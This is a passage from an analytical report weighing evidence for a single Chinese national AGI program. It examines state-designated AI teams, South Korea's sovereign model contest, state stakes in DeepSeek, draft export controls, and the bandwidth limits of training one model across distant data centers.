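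In exchange, the ministry gained little control over the companies. Its rules, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in *Ministry of Science and Technology Notice on the Publication of the Guidance* (2019), had companies apply for the role, propose their own field and pay most of the cost. The ministry wanted one platform per field "in principle" and an annual report from each, but it only "encouraged" the platforms to share technology and resources. The translated text gives just two grounds for shutting a platform, that the company can't carry out its duties or that the platform harms society, although CSET's introduction claims the ministry could shut one at any time for any reason. Neither ground would have let the ministry close the company's other research.

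The fifteen companies therefore shared tools with smaller firms but did not have to share anything with each other. DigiChina found many of them competing in each other's assigned fields, and thought that such platforms would probably have appeared without a central plan. South China Morning Post's *China to boost its 'national team'* reports that the industry ministry separately planned to select up to three companies in each of 17 areas, or as many as 51 in total. Giving the title to so many companies is a form of industrial policy, and it makes the title a poor guide to where the state is concentrating its resources.

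The state used the same approach for language models in July 2023, when it chose Baidu, Huawei, Alibaba, iFlytek, Qihoo 360 and China Mobile to develop national standards under Shanghai AI Lab's leadership. Companies can agree on how to test or describe a model without showing each other how they trained it.

### Peng Cheng Laboratory

The nearest Chinese precedent for a joint frontier project is Peng Cheng Laboratory, which the Guangdong and Shenzhen governments set up in 2018 to pool resources for advanced research. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, gives the fullest account of the lab's role in *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*. The lab describes its work as part of a "new-style whole-of-nation system", Xi Jinping's version of an old approach in which the state brings leading companies and institutes together to solve problems it chooses.

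Unlike the platforms, Peng Cheng helped companies train large models. Huawei used the lab's infrastructure to develop its PanGu language models, which ran on Huawei's Ascend 910 processors. The lab and Baidu introduced a collaborative cloud training method that can reduce the computation needed. Peng Cheng also made its own open-source language model, PengCheng Mind, using Huawei's MindSpore software. It worked with Huawei on China Computing Net, a system meant to supply computing power from many centers the way a grid supplies electricity.

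A state lab combined public computing power with the expertise of leading companies, but it did this one project at a time, and the projects produced several models. Huawei had PanGu, Baidu kept developing its own models, and the lab added another. Other developers kept building models too, and by May 2023 China had at least 79 foundation models, the large general models on which companies build their products.

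Some Chinese scientists considered this a mistake. In 2024 Zhang Yunquan, a computer scientist and member of China's national political advisory body, complained that the "battle of a hundred models" had spread computing power too thinly. He wanted the state to form teams like those of "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the program that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. It would have been odd for him to call for such teams publicly if he knew they already existed, although he might not have known about a secret program.

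MERICS doubted that companies would readily set competition aside to share their resources. Its doubts look reasonable in hindsight, since Moonshot, not a state lab, had the highest-ranked Chinese model in November 2026. Peng Cheng still deserves attention because it has experience with large models, close ties to Huawei and enough political standing that Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang has visited. If Beijing wanted to bring rival labs together, it could start there. A sign of this would be teams from Alibaba or DeepSeek moving in and leaving their own large models unfinished.

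### South Korea's contest

South Korea also set out to create national AI champions, but through a contest. The government launched it in June 2025, aiming to reach at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026) notes that Koreans often describe the contest as the selection of a "national team".

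In August 2025 South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. It turned down Kakao, KT and several others, and planned to eliminate one team every six months, as The Asia Business Daily reported. Each team was a consortium whose companies pooled some of their work, but only within their own team. The government initially put about 200 billion won ($136 million) into the project, according to The Korea Times (2025).

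The first cut, in January 2026, eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI. Naver Cloud had been a favorite, but the ministry found that it had built its entry by fine-tuning foreign models, while the rules required teams to train from scratch (The Korea Herald, *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project*). The ministry then offered a fourth place to any qualified company, including those that had already lost. Naver, NC AI and Kakao all declined. NC AI said it would concentrate on industry-specific AI and AI for robots and other machines.

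The startup Motif Technologies took the place. It received 768 Nvidia B200 chips, the same support as the other teams, along with money for data and the title of "K-AI company", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Technologies Selected in Additional Dokpamo Call*.

In August 2026 the ministry also eliminated Motif, even though Motif's model scored highest of the four teams' on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of ability. Its score of 47 was the highest for any country except the United States and China, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). The other three teams scored 37, 35 and 31. But benchmarks counted for only 40 of the contest's 100 points, and Motif came last with both the experts and the users. 최, 안 and 서 (2026) published the final scores in full in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지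 순*, and they were close: 70.6 for SK Telecom, 69.9 for Upstage, 69.0 for LG and 65.8 for Motif. Lee (2026) reported in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* that Motif objected and asked for the detailed criteria. In October the same three teams were still in the contest.

For a while, the best Korean model by that measure belonged to a company outside the national team, so official selection was not proof that a company had the country's best technology.

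The three remaining teams are now in the last round, with about 1,000 B200s each. *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* (안, 2026) reports that a ministry official valued this allocation at roughly 40 billion won per team for six months. The ministry plans to choose two winners in mid-February 2027 and support them until the end of that year. The teams don't have to share staff, chips or unpublished weights, but they do benefit from joint purchases of data. *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중* (이, 2026) reports that LG has published the weights of its K-EXAONE 2.0 model for anyone to use.

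### South Korea's plan to pool resources

South Korea has since moved much closer to a joint frontier project. The preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026 persuaded officials that the contest was too small, and in October they described a separate program to begin in March 2027. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the government would invest 4.7 trillion won in equity, with 3.9 trillion for 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion for training data. Private companies would have to match the investment. One option is a new company bringing together the country's top model developers.

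Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said the choice had been between giving the rival companies more chips and concentrating everything in one effort. The contestants told the ministry that competing at the frontier would need something like the second option. This is evidence that companies may ask to pool resources simply because none has enough to compete alone.

Most of the plan's increase in computing power would come from new money rather than pooling. Combining the three remaining teams' government chips would triple each team's allocation, while the new program would have ten times as many chips as one team has now, and better ones. The program's goal is modest. According to *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026), Ryu thought it unrealistic to match the richest American companies and hoped to come close to the best Chinese open models.

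Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, thinks it might be more effective to put all the plan's resources into the frontier model, since companies and public bodies will use it once it exists. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) also cites Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University, who wants clearer goals and no duplicate spending on data. But in parliament, the opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha warned that a company with 16 trillion won of public and private capital could give particular interests an exclusive privilege.

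Fear of favoritism led officials to hold an open competition for the work. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, testified that they first meant to give it to the two contest winners, but worried about the reaction if a company's support jumped from 1,000 chips to more than 10,000. As of October 23 he had not decided whether to create a joint company or how much of it the public would own, according to 이 (2026), in *프런티어 AI 경위 따지자…배경훈 "대통령 지시사항이 아니다"*.

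The Straits Times' *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027* (2026) reports that President Lee Jae Myung called the planned model "a national strategic asset" in a November speech. But the contest winners may stay out of the program, and nothing in the plan would stop Naver or Motif from training whatever they can pay for. Many foreign observers would probably take the same phrase as proof of a Manhattan Project if it came from a Chinese speech about a plan with a state-funded company and 10,000 chips.

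### A rough count

The table covers the Chinese and Korean cases. It counts each program once, however many companies took part.

| Program | Teams named | What they had to share | Could others go on training? | Single effort? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese innovation platforms, from 2017 | 15 companies | Tools for smaller firms; nothing with each other | Yes | No |
| Chinese language-model standards group, 2023 | 6 companies, led by a state-backed lab | Work on standards | Yes | No |
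| Peng Cheng Laboratory, from 2018 | No fixed list; Huawei and Baidu were partners | Machines and methods on particular projects | Yes | No |
| South Korean contest, from 2025 | 5 at first, 1 added, 3 left | Some data purchases | Yes | No |
| South Korean frontier program, planned for 2027 | Not yet chosen | Probably chips and data | Yes, under the current plan | Too early to count |

Including Japan's chip consortium and Fifth Generation project, there are six designations or joint projects, and none produced a single national effort. Laplace's rule therefore gives a starting estimate of 1/8, or about 12 percent, for the chance that the next one will. An analyst who started at 5 percent has no reason to go higher, because the rule starts from so few assumptions that it gives a high figure for any small sample. Adding the forty or so Japanese research associations of the 1970s, which also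 produced no single effort, would lower the estimate to about 2 percent.

The six cases are also less informative than they look, because three come from one government within a few years and the innovation platforms date from before large language models became important. A government that wanted a secret program would have no reason to announce a national team, so a count of public designations can't show how common secret programs are. The count mainly shows that governments often give out such titles without taking over the labs.

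### Terms that would carry weight

An analyst can mostly ignore the grand language that will probably accompany the next designation and check what participants must do instead. "National team", "whole-of-nation" and "strategic asset" have all described arrangements in which companies kept competing. The Chinese platform rules required companies to commit their own money and staff but left sharing with other platforms optional. The terms of a single effort would have to make the five features mandatory. Participants would hand their unpublished weights and training methods to a common lab, and would need the program's permission for any frontier training of their own. The program would have first claim on new frontier chips, including those that companies had already ordered. Borrowed researchers would have no fixed return date, and one director could move them between participants' projects.

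Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst sees a 5 percent chance that China has a single national AGI effort. China then names a new AI national team, which the analyst thinks had a probability of 0.8 if a single effort exists and 0.6 if it doesn't. The estimate rises to just under 7 percent. A joint company for frontier training, with its members free to train their own models, is more unusual. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, it would raise the original estimate to about 21 percent. The probability of such a company without a single effort can't be tiny, because South Korea is considering one for reasons of cost. If the members also had to give up their own frontier training, probabilities of 0.3 and 0.01 would raise the original estimate to about 61 percent.

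Beijing might keep such terms secret, though some would be hard to hide. Zhipu and MiniMax have public shareholders and would normally have to disclose an agreement to stop training their main product, unless secrecy law prevented it. South Korea's terms should be easier to see. The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026) reported that parliament passed the 2027 budget on December 2, and the ministry had planned to open the frontier competition as soon as the budget passed. If the winners can keep their own models and take their researchers back, South Korea will have shown that a state can pay for a pooled frontier project without putting its labs under one command. Analysts would then have to consider that China might have the same arrangement.

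## State equity stakes and other controls over AI companies

South Korea may soon own part of a frontier AI company. The Chinese government already owns a small stake in DeepSeek, and it can stop foreigners from buying Chinese labs or obtaining their technology. An analyst needs to know whether any of these powers would let officials choose what a lab trains or only block deals.

The rights attached to shares matter more than the size of the stake. Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes to amend a company's charter, issue new shares or merge, so a founder with that many votes can outvote all other shareholders combined. Even a tiny shareholder can still block the founder if a contract gives it a veto. Investors who come in through a limited partnership have less control, because the general partner votes the partnership's shares and the limited partners mainly collect part of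 the profits.

### DeepSeek's first round

DeepSeek never announced its June 2026 funding round, so most of the details come from unnamed sources. The best public figure for its valuation comes from a disclosure by Anhui Korrun, a listed luggage maker that had money in a fund that bought into DeepSeek. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*, the fund paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect stake of 0.8265 percent, which values DeepSeek at about 351 billion yuan (2.9 billion ÷ 0.008265). Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) relies on the same filing and puts the amount raised at about 50 billion yuan. The valuation is approximate because Korrun did not specify what kind of shares the fund had bought. One of Jiang's sources put the valuation at 400 billion yuan.

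Commercial investors such as Tencent and the battery maker CATL invested through a partnership run by Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder. They got no votes and cannot sell for five years. The National AI Industry Investment Fund bought its shares directly, with votes and no lock-up, according to TrendForce (2026), which relied on The Information's sources. Reuters could not immediately verify these terms, according to Emirates 24/7's *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure*. But a headline in Techmeme's *Sources* attributes the same account of who got votes to Bloomberg's own sources.

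TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026) and TrendForce both put the state fund's contribution at 1 billion yuan. That figure also comes from unnamed sources, and the two reports may rely on the same leak. If it is right, the fund supplied 2 percent of the round and got about 0.3 percent of the company.

A 0.3 percent stake is too small to decide a shareholder vote at DeepSeek. ITHome's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) calculates that Liang still held about 67.4 percent, just over two-thirds, directly and indirectly after a second, larger round. A direct shareholder does have a legal right to see a company's financial reports and the minutes of its shareholder meetings, so the fund may have got more information about DeepSeek than Tencent, which invested ten times as much. To direct the lab's research, the fund would need something like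 a board seat or a veto. None of these accounts mentions one, though it could be in an agreement that nobody has leaked.

Early reports exaggerated the state's part in the deal. In May, Tech Times' *China's State AI Fund Backs DeepSeek in Up-to-$4 Billion Round* (2026) named the AI fund as lead investor and reported that the chip industry's "Big Fund" was also involved. Others expected the Big Fund itself to lead. Jiang reported that Liang was ultimately the largest investor, with about 20 billion yuan of his own money. The two funds are easy to confuse because the Big Fund's third phase supplied nearly all of the AI fund's capital when the government set it up in January 2025. But the AI fund, which has $8.8 billion according to Tech Times, seems to have invested less than 2 percent of its money in DeepSeek. By June, the Big Fund's expected leadership of the round should no longer have counted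 as evidence of consolidation.

### The second round

DeepSeek suspended talks with investors in July, but Liang resumed them within weeks. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, reported that the company paused partly because he was frustrated that remarks attributed to him at an investor meeting had spread online. The remarks, which Bloomberg had not verified, concerned China's reliance on Nvidia chips and its persistent lag behind the United States. After talks resumed, DeepSeek raised its target from 50 billion yuan to 80 billion and then reached about 100 billion in October, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*.

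The final amount was reportedly 105.5 billion yuan. World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄* gives a post-investment valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, while etnet's *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek據報募資1055億元，最新估值或達6078億元* (2026) gives 607.8 billion. Company registration records from November list 31 new investors in a partnership that owns about 17 percent of DeepSeek. Liang owns 99 percent of its general partner, so he controls the partnership's votes as well as his own.

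State-backed investors supplied 27 percent of this round, compared with 2 percent in June, according to a breakdown that The Information obtained for *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* and that World Journal's *DeepSeek第2輪千億融資 騰訊寧王領跑 引30家投資人入場* relays. Their share came to about 28 billion yuan, enough to buy between 4 and 5 percent of the company. China Mobile and CITIC Securities, a state-backed broker, each paid 8 billion yuan, eight times what the AI fund had reportedly paid in June. As limited partners, they got no vote.

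Some state investors stayed out because they would not invest through the partnership, according to World Journal, and those that invested had almost no room to negotiate. State-owned companies had to accept the founder's terms or stay out, which suggests that Beijing was not using the round to take control of DeepSeek.

The published figures also suggest that someone invested outside the partnership. Tencent paid 10 billion yuan for a 9.5653 percent share, so the whole partnership raised about 104.5 billion, roughly 1 billion less than the reported total. Registration records show that DeepSeek's registered capital grew by 3.471 million yuan, but the partnership's stake accounts for only 3.439 million of that. At the round's price, the difference would also be worth about 1 billion yuan. The national AI fund is an obvious candidate, since it bought directly the first time, but these reports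 do not name the investor.

They also leave out whether the new investors face a lock-up and whether any state shareholder has a veto. DeepSeek is preparing to list in Shanghai, and its prospectus should be a much better source on shareholders' rights than anything published so far.

### Golden shares and party committees

The Chinese state can gain influence over a company through a special management share, often called a golden share, which is usually a stake of about 1 percent that comes with a board seat or a veto over certain decisions. The Communist Party proposed trying such shares in 2013 at state media groups that were becoming commercial companies, and officials later extended the idea to private internet platforms. In 2021 a company part-owned by the internet regulator's investment fund took 1 percent of a key ByteDance subsidiary in Beijing and appointed one of the subsidiary's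 three directors. Other governments also use golden shares, including the United States, which obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025.

ByteDance's experience suggests that such a share gives the state little control over AI research. The subsidiary holds licenses for news and video apps, where the government's main concern is what people read and watch. ByteDance has since built its Doubao models in competition with Alibaba and DeepSeek. A state director with a say over content could interfere with a chatbot, but would need different powers to assign the company's researchers to another developer's model.

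The AI fund's stake in DeepSeek is even smaller than a typical golden share. If the prospectus shows that the stake carries a veto over the research budget, that would be strong evidence of state direction. A veto over a sale to foreigners would be ordinary security control.

The party also has its own organizations inside companies. Its constitution calls for one wherever at least three party members work, and company law requires firms to support their activities. In state-owned companies, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In private companies it has no such formal role, but it recruits and trains members, passes on official policy and gives the authorities a contact inside the firm. Large Chinese technology companies normally have a party committee, so finding one at an AI lab is little evidence of a national AGI program, with a likelihood ratio close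 to 1. A new rule requiring the committee to approve training plans would be stronger evidence.

### Manus and foreign investors

The state can also exert control over companies it holds no stake in. Manus, a Chinese startup that makes AI agents, had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy it for a reported $2 billion. In April 2026, China's central planning agency, the NDRC, prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to withdraw. CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* also cites a Financial Times report that China had barred two of the company's founders from leaving the country. Manus announced its separation from Meta in August, and by early September the founders were running it independently again, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

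This was a forceful use of state power against a company based abroad, but the outcome doesn't look like recruitment for a national program. With the sale blocked and two founders reportedly unable to leave, officials had a good opportunity to move the team into a lab of their choice. Asia Society mentioned a report in July that Tencent was buying Manus, but that sale would also have put the company in private hands. This is only modest evidence against a national program, because Manus has built its agents on other companies' models, and a program to train a frontier model might not have wanted its team.

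Beijing also restricts foreign investment in Chinese AI labs. In April 2026 the NDRC told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance to get official clearance before accepting American investment. In June the government tightened its rules on overseas deals that involve Chinese investors, technology or data. Officials then raised the possibility of further limits on who may fund AI startups, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*.

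These limits push labs toward domestic investors, many of them state-backed. A lab running out of cash might have to accept whatever conditions a state investor sets, including conditions on its research. DeepSeek was in a much stronger position because more investors wanted to join its second round than it could accommodate.

### Limits on foreign access to models

According to the same Reuters report, the Commerce Ministry held meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu that covered limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models, including open ones. But lab leaders at a Shanghai conference that July reported no pressure to close their models. Asia Society offered three possible explanations: the labs had not yet heard about the plans, officials disagreed, or the planned limits were narrower than a general move to closed models.

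The draft that followed favors the third explanation. On October 16, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of controlled exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) sets out the terms for frontier models. A developer would need a license to export a model's weights, source code or training methods if the model meets any of these conditions:

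- Its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. No released Chinese model had reached this level by October 20, and the largest had used about a fifth as many.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, or individual weights. Four Chinese models had passed this mark, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.
- It ranks among the world's top ten in public evaluations, which could cover anything from overall performance to how heavily people use it.

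Technology that is already public would be exempt, which gives labs a reason to publish their largest models before the rules take effect. The draft separates model weights from the products and services built on them, according to National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026), so labs might be able to sell foreigners access to a model whose weights they are not allowed to release. The draft would ban some exports, including AI agents for defense and models trained on sensitive national data. The Commerce Ministry's reasons include preventing misuse and keeping AI "under human control", according to Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*.

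The public could comment until November 15. On November 20, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still described the list as a proposal. Exporters already have to register, but the law firm considers it unsettled which activities count. ChinaTalk thinks the registration form may cover publishing a model openly. Registration also applies when a Chinese technology passes to a foreign owner or controller, so a future deal like Meta's would come under export law even if the startup had moved abroad.

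The October draft would close some results to foreigners, as a single national effort would, but it would not make Chinese labs share anything with each other or stop any of them from training. Security concerns explain the draft well, and the United States briefly barred foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced models in June for similar reasons. The draft could still affect research indirectly. Asia Society reports that Chinese labs get a growing share of their revenue from abroad, so some might keep their next model just under 2 trillion parameters to avoid needing a license.

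### Blocking deals and directing research

| Power | What it lets the state do | Could it set a research program? |
|---|---|---|
| AI fund's direct stake in DeepSeek | Vote a tiny share and see company records | No, unless unpublished terms add a veto or more |
| State firms' money in DeepSeek's partnership | Collect part of the profits | No |
| Golden share | Appoint a director or veto certain decisions | Only if those decisions include research |
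| Party committee at a private company | Pass on policy and keep a contact inside | Not formally |
| Investment approval | Turn away foreign buyers and investors | No, though a lab short of money may have to accept a state investor's conditions |
| Export licensing | Keep weights and methods in the country | No, though labs may design models to avoid it |

The state also has informal influence, because a founder who needs official approval to list his company or export a model will listen carefully to officials' suggestions. But the Chinese state had this influence long before it owned any of DeepSeek. Zhejiang authorities were already restricting the company's investors and staff in 2025. If officials could persuade Liang to change his research plans, they could probably have done so then, without buying shares. The purchase therefore adds little to the evidence that the state directs the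 lab.

### National champion or founder's company

Alvin Wang Graylin, writing for Asia Society, describes DeepSeek as partly state-owned. He thinks investors value it so highly because they see it as a national champion and expect the government to support it. The investors in its second funding round fit this reading. They include China Mobile, China Telecom and the chip maker SMIC, and according to etnet, the shareholders now cover almost the entire computing supply chain, from power generation to finished devices. Such a group would suit officials who wanted to build a Chinese AI industry around DeepSeek.

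On the other reading, Liang still controls DeepSeek. He raised about 156 billion yuan in five months, including 20 billion of his own, and gave up almost none of his voting power. Jiang reports that Liang told investors DeepSeek wanted to do whatever would make its models more intelligent, and nothing else. According to Fan and Li, he also promised to keep publishing models, a promise the head of a secret state program would be unlikely to make.

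Founder control better explains the terms of the deals, while the hope of state support helps explain why so many investors accepted them. Both explanations can be true, because a government that likes what Liang is doing can help him without controlling him. He was also pursuing AGI before the state invested. State backing for one company would become a single national effort only if the state also reserved most of the country's frontier chips for that company and made its rivals give way. According to Asia Society, central and local governments are seeking shares in startups generally, and companies with plans abroad often resist because state ownership can hurt them there.

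The terms should slightly reduce an analyst's estimate of the probability of a single national effort. In the earlier example, a state fund's purchase of shares in a leading lab had a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If, after such a purchase, the founder would keep control of the votes with probability 0.4 in a single national effort and 0.8 otherwise, the combined ratio is 1.5 × (0.4 / 0.8), or 0.75. This lowers an estimate of 5 percent to just under 4 percent. The first probability is as high as 0.4 because a state can direct a lab without changing its ownership. If a state body took over the general partner of DeepSeek's partnership and Liang's own shares, the estimate should rise sharply, especially if rival labs were losing control of their research at the same time.

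## Whether China's national computing power network can train one large model

A state AGI program that controlled labs would still need chips to train on. China is linking data centers across the country into a national computing power network, which some foreign reports describe as one giant computer. In December 2025, Gizmodo called a Chinese test network a "giant distributed AI computing pool". If the country's data centers could all train one model together, the state could train it on more chips than any Chinese lab owns.

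The network mostly does scheduling, which means sending each separate job to whichever data center has room for it. To train one large model, it would need aggregation, which means chips in several data centers working on the same training run. Aggregation is much harder, and the Chinese tests of it with published details used between 24 and 1,024 chips.

### From western data centers to a national network

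China's internet companies and their customers are mostly in the east, while land, wind and solar power are cheaper in the west. In 2020, the National Development and Reform Commission planned a program to move computing work westward, and the government launched it as Eastern Data, Western Computing on February 17, 2022. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes it as the fourth of China's national transfer schemes, after those for water, electricity and gas. The program has ten data center clusters in eight hubs: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, the Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao area, Chengdu-Chongqing, Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia.

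China launched the network nine months before ChatGPT came out. Officials did not design it to build large language models, though they may have found new uses for it since.

At the end of 2023 the government set the wider goal of an integrated national network. It asked for ways to connect and schedule machines that have different owners, use different hardware and are in different locations. Hanso reports that the National Data Administration's timetable includes pilot projects until 2026, coverage of large and medium-sized cities by 2028 and completion of the main infrastructure by 2029.

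The 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 continues the network and its state-backed scheduling platforms. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's forum on the plan, says the purpose is to send work to underused data centers and get more out of the hardware China already has. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society notes in the same forum that the plan also calls for exploring "ultra-large" AI computing clusters. A cluster normally means many chips in one place, so these would be a more direct way to train one very large model than the network.

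By June 2026 the state could monitor much of the country's AI computing capacity but could not yet direct it as a whole. Wang and Wu (2026), in *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network*, describe a monitoring system at Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen that covers about 72 percent of this capacity and shows where it is and how busy it is. Later that month Xinwen Lianbo, state television's main news program, reported in *A Rapidly Expanding Computing Network Set to Create Millions of Jobs* (2026) that the laboratory was still developing a command center for large computing tasks. The program also acknowledged that the growth of the data centers was straining the fiber links between east and west. New cables along the high-speed railways carry 16 times as much as the old ones.

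### One job on a scheduling platform

In August 2025 the national platform combined smaller platforms from ten provinces and municipalities, and it had more than 100 computing providers and 1,000 registered business users. *China builds platform to hone AI edge* (Ma, 2025) describes a Beijing healthcare company that ran an AI task on machines in Ningxia, in the northwest, for 10,000 yuan. Buying and maintaining servers would typically have cost more than 2 million yuan, though most of that saving comes from renting machines instead of owning them, which customers can do through any cloud company.

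Such a job is likely to go through the same steps as in a scheduler designed at Purple Mountain Laboratories, a research institute in Nanjing. *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书* (Purple Mountain Laboratories, 2025), a white paper on training across regions, describes these steps. The software first translates the customer's request into a need for chips, storage and network capacity. It finds the data centers with enough suitable chips, then removes those without enough storage and, after that, those with poor connections. The customer picks one of the remaining options. The scheduler sends the program and its settings there, puts the job in the local queue and measures the resources it uses.

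The healthcare company's job ran entirely on machines in Ningxia. Officials usually describe the network as working this way. Zhang Xianghong, who leads a national working group on data infrastructure standards, compared it to a highway on which remote surgery gets the emergency lane, while training large models and rendering films "can wait in line". A government that had built the network mainly to train a frontier model would probably give that training priority.

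### The time it takes to exchange updates

In the simplest form of aggregation, two sites each hold a complete copy of the model and train it on half of every batch. Each site works out how it would adjust the model's parameters. Before the next step, the sites have to exchange these updates and combine them, or the two copies will no longer match. If each site sends its full update to the other at the same time,

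exchange time = 8 × bytes per parameter × parameters / link speed in bits per second

The 8 converts bytes to bits. For a model with one trillion parameters, 2 bytes for each and a link of 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s), this gives

8 × 2 × 10¹² / (4 × 10¹¹) = 40 seconds

If the calculation for each step takes 10 seconds, the chips spend 40 of every 50 seconds waiting. One site working alone would process the whole batch in about 20 seconds. Linking the two sites in this way would make training take two and a half times as long, despite doubling the number of chips.

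Engineers can improve on this by compressing the update, sending part of it while the chips are still calculating, or buying a faster link. At 3,200 Gb/s the exchange takes 5 seconds. But some older lines in western China are much slower. Hanso cites a price of about 160,000 yuan a month for a private 1 Gb/s line. At that rate, 400 Gb/s would cost 64 million yuan a month. A large buyer would lay or lease its own fiber instead, which is easier between two chosen sites than among hundreds.

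### Exchanging updates less often

The sites can also train separately and exchange updates only occasionally. If they exchange updates every 100 steps, they compute for 1,000 seconds and then wait for 40, so waiting takes about 4 percent of the time.

The best-known method of this kind is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for up to several hundred steps. The sites then average the changes to their copies and apply the average to the shared model, with some momentum from earlier rounds. Every site starts the next round from the updated model. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the parameters in portions while training continues, which lowers the peak bandwidth needed between sites.

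The copies can drift apart between exchanges, making their average worse than a model trained on chips in constant contact. In the original experiments, eight groups of chips exchanged updates every 500 steps and matched ordinary training, but the largest model had only 400 million parameters. Researchers at Google later found that the loss of quality grew with the number of separate copies and shrank as the models got larger. The trend with model size is encouraging for training frontier models this way, though the models tested were still much smaller. A lab that has to train 10 percent longer to make up for lost quality has in effect lost about a tenth of its chips.

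The largest public distributed training runs are growing quickly. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on chips spread over three continents. Covenant-72B, presented in March 2026 as the largest run of its kind, has 72 billion parameters and was trained over the ordinary internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens (fragments of words). By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 5 × 10²³ operations, roughly a fortieth of the number used to train the largest Chinese model released by October 2026.

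Big companies with private fiber can already train one model across a few sites. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers, although it gave few details. Using every data center in a country would be harder, because with DiLoCo each site must have enough chips to train a complete copy of the model. A small city data center would not have enough for a trillion-parameter model.

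### Dividing the model between sites

Most Chinese tests use pipeline parallelism, which divides the model's layers among sites. One site runs the early layers and sends its intermediate results to another, which runs the later layers and sends corrections back. The sites never have to exchange the full set of weights. *CrossPipe* (2025) compares ways of training across data centers and finds pipeline parallelism the most feasible. *GeoPipe* (Zhang, 2025) reports an experiment on Huawei's Ascend equipment that carried out much of the communication during calculation and cut the chips' idle time by up to 79 percent.

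The amount of data crossing the boundary depends on how many tokens the model processes and how many numbers represent each one. DeepSeek-V3 uses 7,168 numbers per token. At 2 bytes each, that is about 14 kilobytes per token in each direction. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in about two months, and matching that pace across two sites would require about 330 Gb/s each way. The 400 Gb/s link that was far too slow for exchanging full updates could just about carry this.

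Fiber capacity alone therefore doesn't rule out a serious training run at two sites. The practical problems are that each extra site creates another boundary for data to cross, a slow group of chips delays all the others, and a broken cable stops the whole run.

### The 2,000-kilometer test

China's Future Network Test Facility, an experimental network known in English as CENI, passed its national acceptance review in Nanjing on December 3, 2025. It has 55,000 kilometers of optical fiber in 40 cities. China Daily's *China innovates network technology, achieving efficient data transmission* (2025) reported that the network moved 72 terabytes of telescope data in 1.6 hours, compared with 699 days over the traditional internet. The comparison is less impressive than it sounds because taking 699 days implies a connection of about 9.5 megabits per second, slower than ordinary home broadband. The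 1.6-hour transfer implies about 100 gigabits per second, which is fast, but at that speed two sites would need 160 seconds to exchange updates for a model with a trillion parameters.

The claims about AI came from Liu Yunjie, the engineer in charge of the project. According to Science and Technology Daily's *我国信息通信领域首个国家重大科技基础设施投运* (2025), he said that training across 2,000 kilometers could be 98 percent as efficient as training in one data center with the same computing power. He also said that each step in training a model with around 100 billion parameters took about 16 seconds. The acceptance committee found that the project had met its construction goals, but the newspaper does not report how many chips the test used or whether anyone independent checked the training figures.

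Purple Mountain Laboratories' white paper, published four months earlier, describes a 2,000-kilometer test with the same 98 percent result. The test used 24 Nvidia H20s, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, at data centers in places including Qingyang in the northwest and Hangzhou in the east. The model was a version of Mixtral, an open French model, enlarged to 101 billion parameters. The laboratory ran it at one site and then at two, under different conditions.

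| Run | Seconds per step | Speed compared with one site |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 60.7 | 100% |
| Two sites, basic method | 68.4 | 89% |
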